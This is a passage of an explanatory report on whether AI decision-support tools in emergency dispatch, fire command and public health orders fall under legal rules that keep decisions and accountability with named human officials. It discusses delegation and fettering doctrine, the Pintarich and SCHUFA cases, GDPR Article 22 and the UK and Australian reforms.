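# Whether AI decision support falls under human-accountability requirements in emergency services and clinical public health

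## Decisions, advice and named responsibility

Ambulance services, fire departments, hospitals and public health authorities use decision support software to advise staff on urgent decisions, such as which caller to help first, when to pull a crew out of a burning building, or whom to isolate. The software supplies information, a score, an alert or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. Statutes and service rules usually specify who that person is, and a mix of law and professional practice is meant to keep both the decision and the duty to answer for it with that person. It is often hard to tell whether a particular tool fits this arrangement or undermines it.

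In a hypothetical case, a woman calls the emergency number about her 61-year-old father, who is dizzy and has vomited but feels better lying down. Before the dispatcher has finished her questions, software monitoring the call suggests a nurse's advice instead of an ambulance. The dispatcher can press one button to transfer the call to the nurse line, or another to open a form on which she must explain why she disagrees. Three more calls are waiting and the suggestion looks sensible, so she transfers the call. The case raises the question of who decided not to send an ambulance.

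The dispatcher appears to be responsible for the decision, because her name is in the log. But a software company chose the score at which the box appears, a medical director approved that score, and a manager decided that dispatchers who disagree must fill in a form. None of them heard the call. Such a case is plausible, since Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

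### The people who decide

The question comes up in four settings, and the decision-maker's authority has a different basis in each. In clinical care, the treating doctor, nurse or paramedic decides, under a personal licence that a regulator can take away. In call handling and dispatch, the call-taker or dispatcher ("telecommunicator" in American agencies) decides, with authority that typically comes from an employer's rules and a written protocol. At a fire, the incident commander, the officer in charge of operations, decides, and command can pass to more senior officers as they arrive. Public health orders are the most formal of the four. Because they restrict people's liberty, a statute names the office that makes them. In Ontario, a medical officer of health can order a person with a communicable disease to isolate. In England, a magistrate makes such an order on a local authority's application.

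Here, "named official" means anyone to whom a statute or a rule of the service gives a decision in this way. The four have very different amounts of time to decide. A dispatcher settles a call in a minute or two and then takes the next one, while a health officer may have a day and a lawyer to consult. The dispatcher therefore has much less time to consider the same recommendation, even when it is displayed in the same way.

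People use "responsible" to mean responsible for a task, accountable or liable, and these can apply to different parties. Suppose the father's dizziness was a stroke, and he died waiting for the nurse. The dispatcher was responsible for the task because handling that call was her job. The chief of the service is accountable for it, so the city council or a coroner can demand an explanation and attach consequences to the answer, even though the chief was asleep at the time. Courts decide who is liable, and that may be a different party again. In common-law countries an employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, so the family would probably sue the service rather than the dispatcher, though many US states give 911 services partial immunity from such claims.

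The software can carry out a task, but nobody can discipline it, question it under oath or collect damages from it. The company that made the software may be accountable, but it took no part in the call.

### What the software does

Decision support takes many forms, and vendors also use the name for some products that aren't decision support. The invented call could have unfolded in six ways.

| Role of the software | On the invented call | What remains for the dispatcher |
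|---|---|---|
| Displays facts | The caller's location and earlier calls from the same number | Everything, including what to ask next |
| Summarises | Three lines on what the caller has reported so far | The judgement, on a selection of facts she did not make |
| Scores | A low urgency rating | Working out what the rating justifies |
| Recommends one action | The box suggesting the nurse line | Accepting, or overriding and explaining why |
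| Acts unless stopped | The call moves to the nurse line in ten seconds unless she presses a key | Noticing in time |
| Acts alone | The software answers, questions the caller and books a nurse's call | Nothing on this call |

Software supports a decision when it displays, summarises, scores or recommends, and a person then decides. Once it acts alone, or acts unless someone stops it, it is no longer decision support, even if it is marketed as such. Decision support has its own risks. If a caller mentions that her father's speech is slurred and the summary omits this, a dispatcher who relies on the summary is still free to decide but lacks a relevant fact.

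Real systems span the whole table. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) describes AI in emergency centres as a "decision-support tool" and gives examples from translation to call triage (sorting callers by urgency). Wildfire sensors, which feed the 911 alerting system and attach thermal images, display facts. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picks out keywords and alerts a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live. Although the software doesn't determine what the caller receives, it does determine which calls get a second listener, and a caller in serious trouble who uses none of the keywords may not get one.

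Orleans Parish, Louisiana, has gone much further, using AI first for 911 calls about road accidents, whereas most centres start with non-emergency calls. In a fact sheet from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the parish's communications district explains that AI triages calls when every telecommunicator is busy, particularly calls from the area around an incident the centre already knows about. This makes the tool hard to classify, because it assists a person when staff are available but handles callers without one when they are all busy. A classification therefore has to apply to each use of the software rather than to the product.

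Even AI that handles only non-emergency calls depends on triage, because someone or something must first decide that a call is not an emergency. Many centres are short of staff and receive many non-emergency calls, and some now give those calls to AI, as Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is introducing such a system in phases, with support for several languages. Where the public has a separate number for minor matters, callers do the triage themselves, and some will get it wrong, as the daughter in the invented case might well have done by dialling the non-emergency line.

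### How common it is

The newest figure comes from the "State of AI in Public Safety" survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating AI". This includes centres where a manager is still comparing products, so 42% is an upper limit on live use. The respondents wanted AI to begin with routine work (transcription, non-emergency calls, translation) and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

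One day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported on research by APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. The three priority uses were the same. The two articles probably describe a single survey. If they do, a vendor helped produce it, and most of the difference between 42% and two-thirds comes from how much "exploring" covers.

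An earlier survey of 1,379 staff also produced a figure of 42%, but this was the share working in centres that were interested in AI and not yet using it, as Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reported in 2025. Among centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Most use was therefore for modest tasks. However, when asked what would most lighten their workload, 49% of staff named automated triage, second only to translation at 55%.

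Short staffing and stress help explain this. Police1, which says the vendor Carbyne and the 9-1-1 association NENA were behind that survey, reported that 74% of centres had open positions and that nearly 70% of telecommunicators felt stress before every shift. Recommendations are most useful to tired dispatchers with calls waiting, who also have the least time to question them.

Written policy has not kept up with the use of AI. In a 2026 survey of 1,975 people across policing, corrections, emergency communications, fire and ambulance work, 23% used AI in their daily work and half of agencies had no policy on it, according to PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*. PowerDMS sells policy-management software, so it benefits from this finding, and the sample covers much more than dispatch. Still, an agency with no AI policy has no written rule for what a dispatcher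 should do when she disagrees with an AI tool.

### Is advice that everyone follows still advice?

On one view, the box does not change who decides. The dispatcher can hear the daughter's voice, ask another question, and send the ambulance if she fills in a form. Officials have always relied on advice, and a surgeon who relies on a laboratory report still performs the operation. Dispatchers worked from scripted protocols long before AI. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* lists among its news a partnership with the company GovWorx to build APCO's protocols into an assistant called CommsCoach ASSIST, which could fairly be seen as moving the old card onto a screen. There is also a practical argument for this view. If frequent agreement turned advice into a decision, a more accurate tool would create more legal trouble, and a cautious service would do best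 to buy a mediocre one.

The opposing view is that advice people nearly always follow is itself the decision, whoever presses the button. Changing the software's threshold would change which callers get ambulances, while replacing the dispatcher would not. The software also makes it easier to agree, which takes one click, than to disagree, which requires a form. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, also give reason to doubt that people catch errors merely because they are free to. On this view, a protocol card is not a good comparison, because the medical director can read the card line by line and know beforehand what it will produce. Recording the dispatcher's name in the log may even do harm, because she can then be blamed for a choice she barely made.

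The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether a dispatcher is making decisions or passing along the software's suggestions, though both sides cite it. If the software makes suggestions on 1,000 calls and is wrong on 30, two dispatchers could each accept 980 suggestions and override 20, giving both an acceptance rate of 98%. If all 20 of the first dispatcher's overrides correct errors, she is deciding. If the second overrides suggestions roughly at random, he would be expected to catch fewer than one error (20 × 0.03 = 0.6), and he is mostly passing along the software's output. To distinguish between them, the service has to know what they do when the software is wrong, and it can identify those calls only by following up the patients. The sceptics are right that a name in a log is little evidence that a person made the decision, but a high acceptance rate alone is also little evidence that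 the person did not.

### Three kinds of rule

"Human-accountability requirement" is an umbrella term for rules that attach to quite different things.

Courts in England, Canada and Australia generally hold that when a statute gives an official a discretion, the official must exercise it. An official can fail to do so by delegating the discretion to someone or something else, by fettering it (binding themselves in advance to a rule or an output), or by acting under dictation (signing in their own name while in fact following another's instruction). These failures all concern the official's conduct, and whether the other party was a minister, a consultant or a computer is secondary.

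Laws on automated decisions focus on the person affected. The best known, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A tool that warns an incident commander of a failing roof would normally fall outside such a law, even if the commander follows its warnings without question, because its output concerns a building.

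Product and professional rules apply before anyone has used the tool to make a decision. The EU AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops or markets a system, and on the deployer, which uses it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, those duties include human oversight. Professional rules bind the user through a licence or a standard of practice. Some are still being written; APCO International has a working group drafting an operational standard for AI in emergency communications centres.

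A tool can fall under one kind of rule and not the others. Suppose the invented call is made in an EU city where the dispatcher works under her employer's protocol and no statute gives her the decision. The limits on handing over a statutory power would then barely apply. If she really weighs the suggestion, the decision does not rest solely on automated processing. But the AI Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use, so the provider and the deployer can owe duties whether or not she follows the suggestion. By contrast, suppose a medical officer of health in Ontario signs forty isolation orders straight from a ranked spreadsheet, without reading the files. No one would regulate the spreadsheet as an AI product, but the orders could still be open to challenge because the statute gave the judgement to the medical officer and she did not exercise it.

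## Finding who holds the power and whether it can be handed over

The forty isolation orders in the Ontario example were open to challenge because a statute gave the judgement to the medical officer of health. Whether a tool can cause this problem depends on the wording of the power, so an assessor should read the legislation before watching the vendor's demonstration. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) said the "first and fundamental question" is whether a public body has the legal power to decide in this way at all. The search has five steps.

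1. Find the provision that confers the power. A protocol or a job description is not enough. If there is no provision, as for many dispatchers, the employer's rules govern and the doctrines below barely apply.
2. Write down exactly whom it names: a minister, a medical officer of health or, in many fire statutes, whoever is in charge at the scene.
3. Look for an express right to delegate, and check who may receive the power.
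4. List what the named official must consider, or be satisfied of, before acting.
5. Search the same Act, and any general Act on electronic decisions, for a rule on computers.

Section 8AAG of Australia's Taxation Administration Act 1953 lets the Commissioner of Taxation remit (cancel) interest on late tax. It is a useful example because a court had to decide whether anyone had used this power. The Commissioner had delegated it to Deputy Commissioners, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in a Deputy Commissioner's name. Where the interest arose from late payment, the Commissioner must first be satisfied, for instance, that the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit its effects, or that special circumstances make remission fair. The section itself contains no rule on computers. The natural conclusion is that the Hobart officer could cancel the interest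 but a program could not.

Decision support can go wrong at step four even when a person clearly makes the decision. An official can follow a prompt and ignore matters the statute requires them to consider, or can use an output for a purpose it was not meant for, as when a health officer decides whom to isolate from a score that predicts hospital admissions. Sales would have courts check whether the official considered the relevance of the tool's inputs, its accuracy in live use, the factors it leaves out, and how uncertain the causal link is between inputs and prediction.

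### Delegation and acting in a minister's name

When Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, English courts presume that nobody else may take it. This presumption against sub-delegation, as Sales explained, is meant to stop the named person from passing on responsibility along with the work. If a health officer sets software to issue an isolation order whenever a laboratory result meets certain criteria, the officer has handed over the decision, and without clear statutory authority the orders are probably unlawful. The officer still makes the decision if the software only gathers the result, the address and the list of contacts, and drafts an order for the officer to accept, change or discard.

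An express right to delegate may not make an automated decision lawful. Legislators have rarely had software in mind when writing such clauses, and Sales warned in a lecture against assuming that a power to delegate to a human also covers an automated system. The lecture does not bind courts, but a service that relies on such a clause for automation takes a risk it could avoid by keeping a person involved in the decision.

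Ministers' powers work differently. In Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that officials may use a minister's powers in the minister's name. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that this "Carltona principle" involves no delegation, because the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" and the decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Sales also thought that nobody should assume the principle extends to a program the department runs. The Carltona judgment gives grounds for caution, since the court relied on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament for choosing an official senior enough for the task, and a program has no rank. A department that let software grant and refuse permits in the minister's name, with no official looking at any of them, would stretch the principle a long way. The principle would comfortably cover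 an authorised official who reads the software's analysis and then signs for the minister.

The Carltona principle has limits even when a human makes the decision. In the 1970s the authorities in Northern Ireland interned Gerry Adams under an order made by a junior minister. Decades later, the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the order personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape (Parpworth, 2020, *Held to account*). Daly points out in *Escape from Carltona?* that liberty interests also seemed to weigh against the principle in a 2015 case on prisons, though older authority casts doubt on whether the stakes matter. Isolation orders also restrict liberty. In any case, Carltona developed for ministers and their departments, so a medical officer of health or a fire chief will usually need statutory authority to delegate.

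It is uncertain how firmly English courts would apply this rule against delegation to software. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) argues that the non-delegation doctrine began in the 1940s as a way to keep discretion and political accountability with the decision-maker, but has since come to permit a great deal of delegation. Butler concludes that the doctrine faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithmic decisions.

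### Fettering and dictation

An official who keeps a power can still fetter it, but not every fixed rule does so. Under British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1971), an authority in English law may adopt a general policy if it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A health officer may therefore adopt a working rule that people above a certain risk score should isolate. The officer fetters the discretion if the system has no way to handle unusual cases, or if staff may never depart from the score. For example, a man who scores high but lives alone on a farm should be able to get a different answer.

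Sales suggested that this doctrine may confine AI to an aid where the statute confers a discretion, such as a triage system that raises "red flags" for a human to examine. On the other side, he noted that the Supreme Court has held that people are in some circumstances entitled to a decision that follows the state's own policy, and that software applies a policy more evenly than tired officials do. Uniform outputs therefore do not prove fettering. A court would want to know whether anyone could make an exception and whether anyone looked for the cases that needed one.

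Sales cited H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970) as a case on acting under dictation. The housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* quotes the judge's conclusion that it was "not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible". The judge also wrote that the minister had "fettered himself", which shows how far the doctrines of dictation and fettering overlap. Cornerstone Barristers add that decision-makers often follow technical advice, and no court regards that alone as unlawful. In Loielo v Giles, which concerned Melbourne's 2020 curfew, the complaint was that a public health official had acted under dictation from a political leader.

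The Ontario officer who signed straight from the spreadsheet would breach this doctrine, but she could have complied by checking each file, however often she then agreed with the ranking. Sales's test for software requires the official to exercise meaningful rather than token oversight, to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to have considered all the relevant data.

### Handing a decision outside a US agency

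US federal courts look closely at who receives the power. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with rivals, and the FCC passed much of that job to state regulators. The D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, struck this down. It held that an agency may presumptively delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but to outsiders, public or private, only with affirmative evidence that Congress authorised it. The court reasoned that responsibility clearly stays with the agency when a subordinate decides, but that "lines of accountability may blur" when an outsider does, and the outsider may pursue its own aims. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to an area of law that had looked chaotic.

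The court allowed three kinds of outside help. An agency may make its approval depend on someone else's reasonably related decision, as when a federal beach superintendent required drivers to hold the neighbouring town's permit. It may also use outsiders to gather facts and give advice. But it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice, even if it vaguely claims to have the final say. Under the FCC's scheme, a party unhappy with a state's ruling could petition the FCC, but had no assurance of when or whether it would respond. An override button on an AI tool seems rather similar to that right to petition if staff have no time to press it.

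In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company largely administered. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court held that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice. That case concerned a federal agency, but most American dispatchers, fire chiefs and health officers hold their powers under state or local law, so their lawyers need to check the state's own rule on delegation.

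A program is neither a subordinate nor an outside party. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argued that federal agencies can use machine learning without breaking the constitutional or implied statutory limits on delegation. They regarded a tool that only informs an official's independent judgement as no different from other research. They found systems that determine the outcome harder, such as one that automatically shuts off a pipeline when it forecasts danger, but gave three reasons why courts should tolerate even these. First, an algorithm lacks the self-interest that makes delegation to private firms so objectionable. Second, officials choose its objective and can reject its output or switch it off. Third, it is ultimately a measuring instrument. An official who uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish has delegated nothing to the thermometer, and a federal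 court let the FCC rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences because the FCC remained the judge of the public interest.

The argument is persuasive for support tools and weaker for other systems. A thermometer measures a quantity that everyone agrees matters, whereas a triage score also contains a judgement about how many missed strokes are acceptable for each ambulance dispatch avoided. Coglianese and Lehr could reply that authorised officials make that judgement when they specify the system. Officials often do, but the argument depends on it, and so fails if a vendor chose the threshold and the agency never examined it. Coglianese and Lehr also conceded that in fast settings officials may be able to correct a system only afterwards, which is little help to a caller who needed an ambulance immediately.

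Part of their statutory argument is also out of date. They expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the Chevron doctrine, though they noted that this might change. The Supreme Court abandoned Chevron in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves whether a statute that gives a power to "the Secretary" allows a program to exercise it. Their central argument does not depend on Chevron. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) went further and suggested that responsible use of algorithms might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current practice.

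### The tax office letter

In an Australian case, a tax official let a computer-generated letter go out without reading it. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, about $335,000 of it interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, the Hobart officer who handled the request, spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a "template bulk issue letter". A system elsewhere generated the letter and sent it on 8 December over a Deputy Commissioner's name. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest.

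Celantano had not seen the letter before it was sent. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest, and he believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much interest. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* says the system did not let him customise the text or the interest calculation. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the power had been used when the letter was issued and that nobody could use it again.

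In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich lost even though all three appeal judges read the letter as he did, as an offer to settle the whole debt. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about time to pay but none about the interest, so the letter expressed a decision that nobody had made. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether to trust official letters, but they thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

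Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the idea that a decision requires a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", given how many government decisions automated systems already made. He would have considered whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was doing his job, and chose to generate the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents and signs it unchecked. He thought that letting the office disown the letter because of its officer's state of mind would overturn basic principles of administrative law. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018, so the majority's view stands (The Tax Institute, 2018).

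Suppose a health officer signs a batch of machine-generated isolation orders without looking at them. On the majority's approach, there may be no decision behind any of the orders, which would help a person who wants to be free of one. But the same reasoning would let the health authority disown a letter that released someone from isolation by mistake, even after that person had relied on it and gone back to work. On Kerr's approach, both the order and the letter count as decisions. The isolated person would then have to argue that the order was badly made because the officer acted under dictation or ignored what the statute required. Kerr's approach seems better at keeping officials answerable for what goes out under their names, while the majority's puts more weight on a human having thought about the case.

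The majority's test is also easier to pass than it sounds. An officer who glances at a recommendation, agrees with it and signs has still reached a conclusion, and Pintarich's case gives little reason to doubt that this is a decision. The test therefore excludes cases where the official never considered the question, while carelessness is a matter for the doctrines of fettering and dictation. The majority also accepted that their description of a decision may not suit every legal issue.

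### Deeming a computer's decision to be an official's

A legislature can avoid the mental-process problem by statute. Section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr mentioned, allows computer programs to make decisions that count as a government agency's own. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because the law treats the agency as having made the decision even if no one there made it.

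The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) sets out a standard approach for the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills. A system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The provision must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility, and it usually deems the system's decision to be that person's. The nominee is usually the minister or the head of the department. The note also allows the nominee to be "the entity itself" where the body has its own legal personality, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. It defines automated decision-making broadly enough to include recommendations and summaries, but requires express authority only where the system itself decides.

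One objection to a deeming clause is that it preserves responsibility only on paper. A department head whom the law treats as the author of 50,000 decisions has read none of them, and may be no better able than anyone else to explain why the system refused a particular person. Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, alleges in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new tools in aged care and disability support leave humans little capacity to override the computer. This is an advocate's account, since she is campaigning for a new law, but a deeming clause would do nothing to fix the problem she describes.

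Deeming gives the affected person a decision that exists in law and a named office to challenge, and the agency cannot reply, as the tax office did, that nobody had decided anything. Any further benefit depends on whether someone can replace a wrong decision in time. OPC tells departments to work out how such substitutions fit with the ordinary routes of review, including whether the affected person can have the substituted decision reviewed on its merits. Substitution may be enough for a business name, since an official can register it next week, but it comes too late for someone whose ambulance never came. Deeming therefore suits rule-bound, reversible decisions, and most decisions in emergency services are neither rule-bound nor reversible.

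Under OPC's guidance, departments that want a system to exercise discretion, or to evaluate something like whether a person has made reasonable efforts, should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Parliamentary committees will then examine whether the system could fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that need individual treatment.

### Australia's unfinished reform

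Australia has no general statute on automated government decisions. Pressure for one comes from Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. The royal commission on Robodebt reported in 2023 and called on the government to consider a consistent legislative framework, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and was still considering a framework in its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September, and complains in *Automated Decision-Making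 (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the promised framework still does not exist.

From 10 December 2026, organisations under the federal Privacy Act will have a narrower duty to include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that this also covers a program that does something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, so the duty applies to some decision support. It requires disclosure but does not determine who may decide. The federal measures will also not apply to most of the services this report covers, because Australian states run the ambulance services, fire services and public hospitals.

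In the meantime, under the Australian government's *Accountability* guidance, federal agencies should consider whether an AI system's design fits the scope of the decision-maker's discretion, ensures that the decision-maker takes the required matters into account, and lets them override or disregard the output. Once the system is running, the decision-maker needs to know its limits and how it reaches a conclusion, and the agency should decide what records to keep of the person's reasoning wherever the law calls for judgement. Those records can settle a case. Celantano could not remember his conversation with Pintarich by the time of the trial, and the courts worked out what he had and had not decided partly from a note he had typed into the file that week.

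## Testing whether advice counts as an automated decision

Celantano's file note mattered because the test in public law is what the official did with a power. Whether a law on automated decisions applies depends instead on how much the software contributed. Some of these laws apply only when no person plays a real part, while others apply as soon as software supports someone's judgement. An ambulance service might have to do little more than list a tool publicly in one jurisdiction, but need specific legislation to use the same tool in another.

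Suppose an ambulance service has 40 patients waiting. Software scores each patient from the call record and sorts the list, highest score first. When a crew is free, the dispatcher sends it to the patient at the top. Dispatchers may move any patient up or down the list without asking permission, but they do this for only 2 in 100 patients. The score is decision support, at least formally, because a person sends every ambulance.

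The table lists the tests that such a tool might meet. The American and Canadian federal rules bind only federal bodies, which run few ambulances, so for most services those rules are useful mainly as examples of a different threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Does it reach pure advice? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment | A decision "based solely on automated processing", which can be a score that others draw strongly on | Only where people nearly always follow it | A ban, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legislation; fewer exceptions for health data |
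| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision | No, if a person really considers it | Permission with safeguards; close to a ban for health data |
| US federal agencies: memorandum M-25-21 | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Yes, if it carries enough of the weight | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight |
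| Canadian federal institutions: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system used to "make or support" an administrative decision | Yes | Impact assessment, then duties that rise with the stakes |
| New York: LOADinG Act as signed in 2024 (human-review rules never took effect) | Software used to "automate, support, or replace" human decision-making | Yes | Human review and impact assessments |
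| New York: provisions that remain | AI that would "meaningfully influence" outcomes for the public | Yes | A public inventory of state agencies' tools; limits on replacing staff |

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions that have significant effects. An analysis of SCHUFA on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, sets out the article's conditions. A longer wait for an ambulance can be significant, but on a plain reading the queue score falls outside Article 22 because the dispatcher decides where each crew goes.

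The SCHUFA case made that reading harder to defend. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority and then went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

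The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, from the legal news service Law360, quotes the finding that a poor score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's work would be treated as preparation and Article 22 would be easy to circumvent. OQ would also have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have owed her one. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

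It is unclear whether the judgment covers the queue score. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court tied its reasoning to "circumstances such as" those, which involved three parties. An ambulance service that runs its own software both produces the score and acts on it, so a patient can demand an explanation from the service and there is no gap in protection. A vendor that hosts the software usually handles the data on the service's instructions, whereas SCHUFA compiled scores on its own account. The service's lawyers could therefore reasonably argue that the judgment doesn't apply. The patient's lawyers could reply that an organisation shouldn't be able to escape the rule by bringing the scoring in-house. This seems the better reading of Article 22's purpose, though the Court has not said so.

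The service could still fall under Article 22 even if it won that argument. EU data protection regulators adopted guidelines in 2018 under which a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer has to meet much the same test that Sales proposed for officials who use software. A dispatcher who sends crews down the list without reading it does not meet that test.

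SCHUFA also leaves a measurement problem. Verfassungsblog notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. That description was essentially an acceptance rate. A judge who looked only at how often staff follow the queue score could not distinguish between the two dispatchers described earlier, who shared a 98% acceptance rate though only one was really deciding.

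If Article 22 applies, an ambulance service has few lawful ways to use its queue score. The ordinary exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Because the score uses health data, the service needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. A patient having a stroke cannot meaningfully consent to a scoring method, so the service would have to find such a law or give dispatchers a meaningful role in the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated.

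### Later cases and the EU's reform

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a formula is not enough. The ruling concerns what the person may learn once Article 22 applies, and it did not change the threshold set in SCHUFA for when the article applies.

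Legislation could change when advice counts as an automated decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have listed the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a "prohibition with limited exceptions". Because the text kept the word "solely", it would mainly have affected when such decisions are lawful, and less whether advice counts as one.

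The member states no longer seem interested in changing Article 22. A draft of their first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The package's AI provisions have since become law, but its data protection provisions were still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Until both adopt a new text, Article 22 and SCHUFA remain the law.

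EDRi campaigns against the package, and sceptics of the GDPR doubted that new wording would achieve much by itself. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that the authorities who turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would also read any new exemptions narrowly.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which have applied since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers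 can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

For most data, the Act is more permissive than the EU's rule. An organisation may take solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a significant decision based even partly on health data still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. British and EU law therefore treat the queue score similarly.

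The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, long advised that a process is not solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it to the individual. That advice predates the Act, and the regulator set out to replace it, so a service should check the current edition. Ranked lists are hard to classify under the older wording because the dispatcher may weigh up the result for some patients and not for others.

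Suppose a crew comes free every ten minutes, and each time the dispatcher reads the top three entries on the software's list carefully and sometimes swaps them. A woman in fourteenth place will wait about two hours and twenty minutes, and for most of that time nobody will read her entry. A person is plainly involved if the decision is where to send the crew, but no person is involved if the decision is whether the woman waits another hour. The service would prefer the first description, but the second is what the woman experiences, and Article 22 and its British successor protect individuals. Having staff review the whole list at intervals, including the people at the bottom, would strengthen the service's legal position more than swapping the top entries more often.

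### "Principal basis" in US federal agencies

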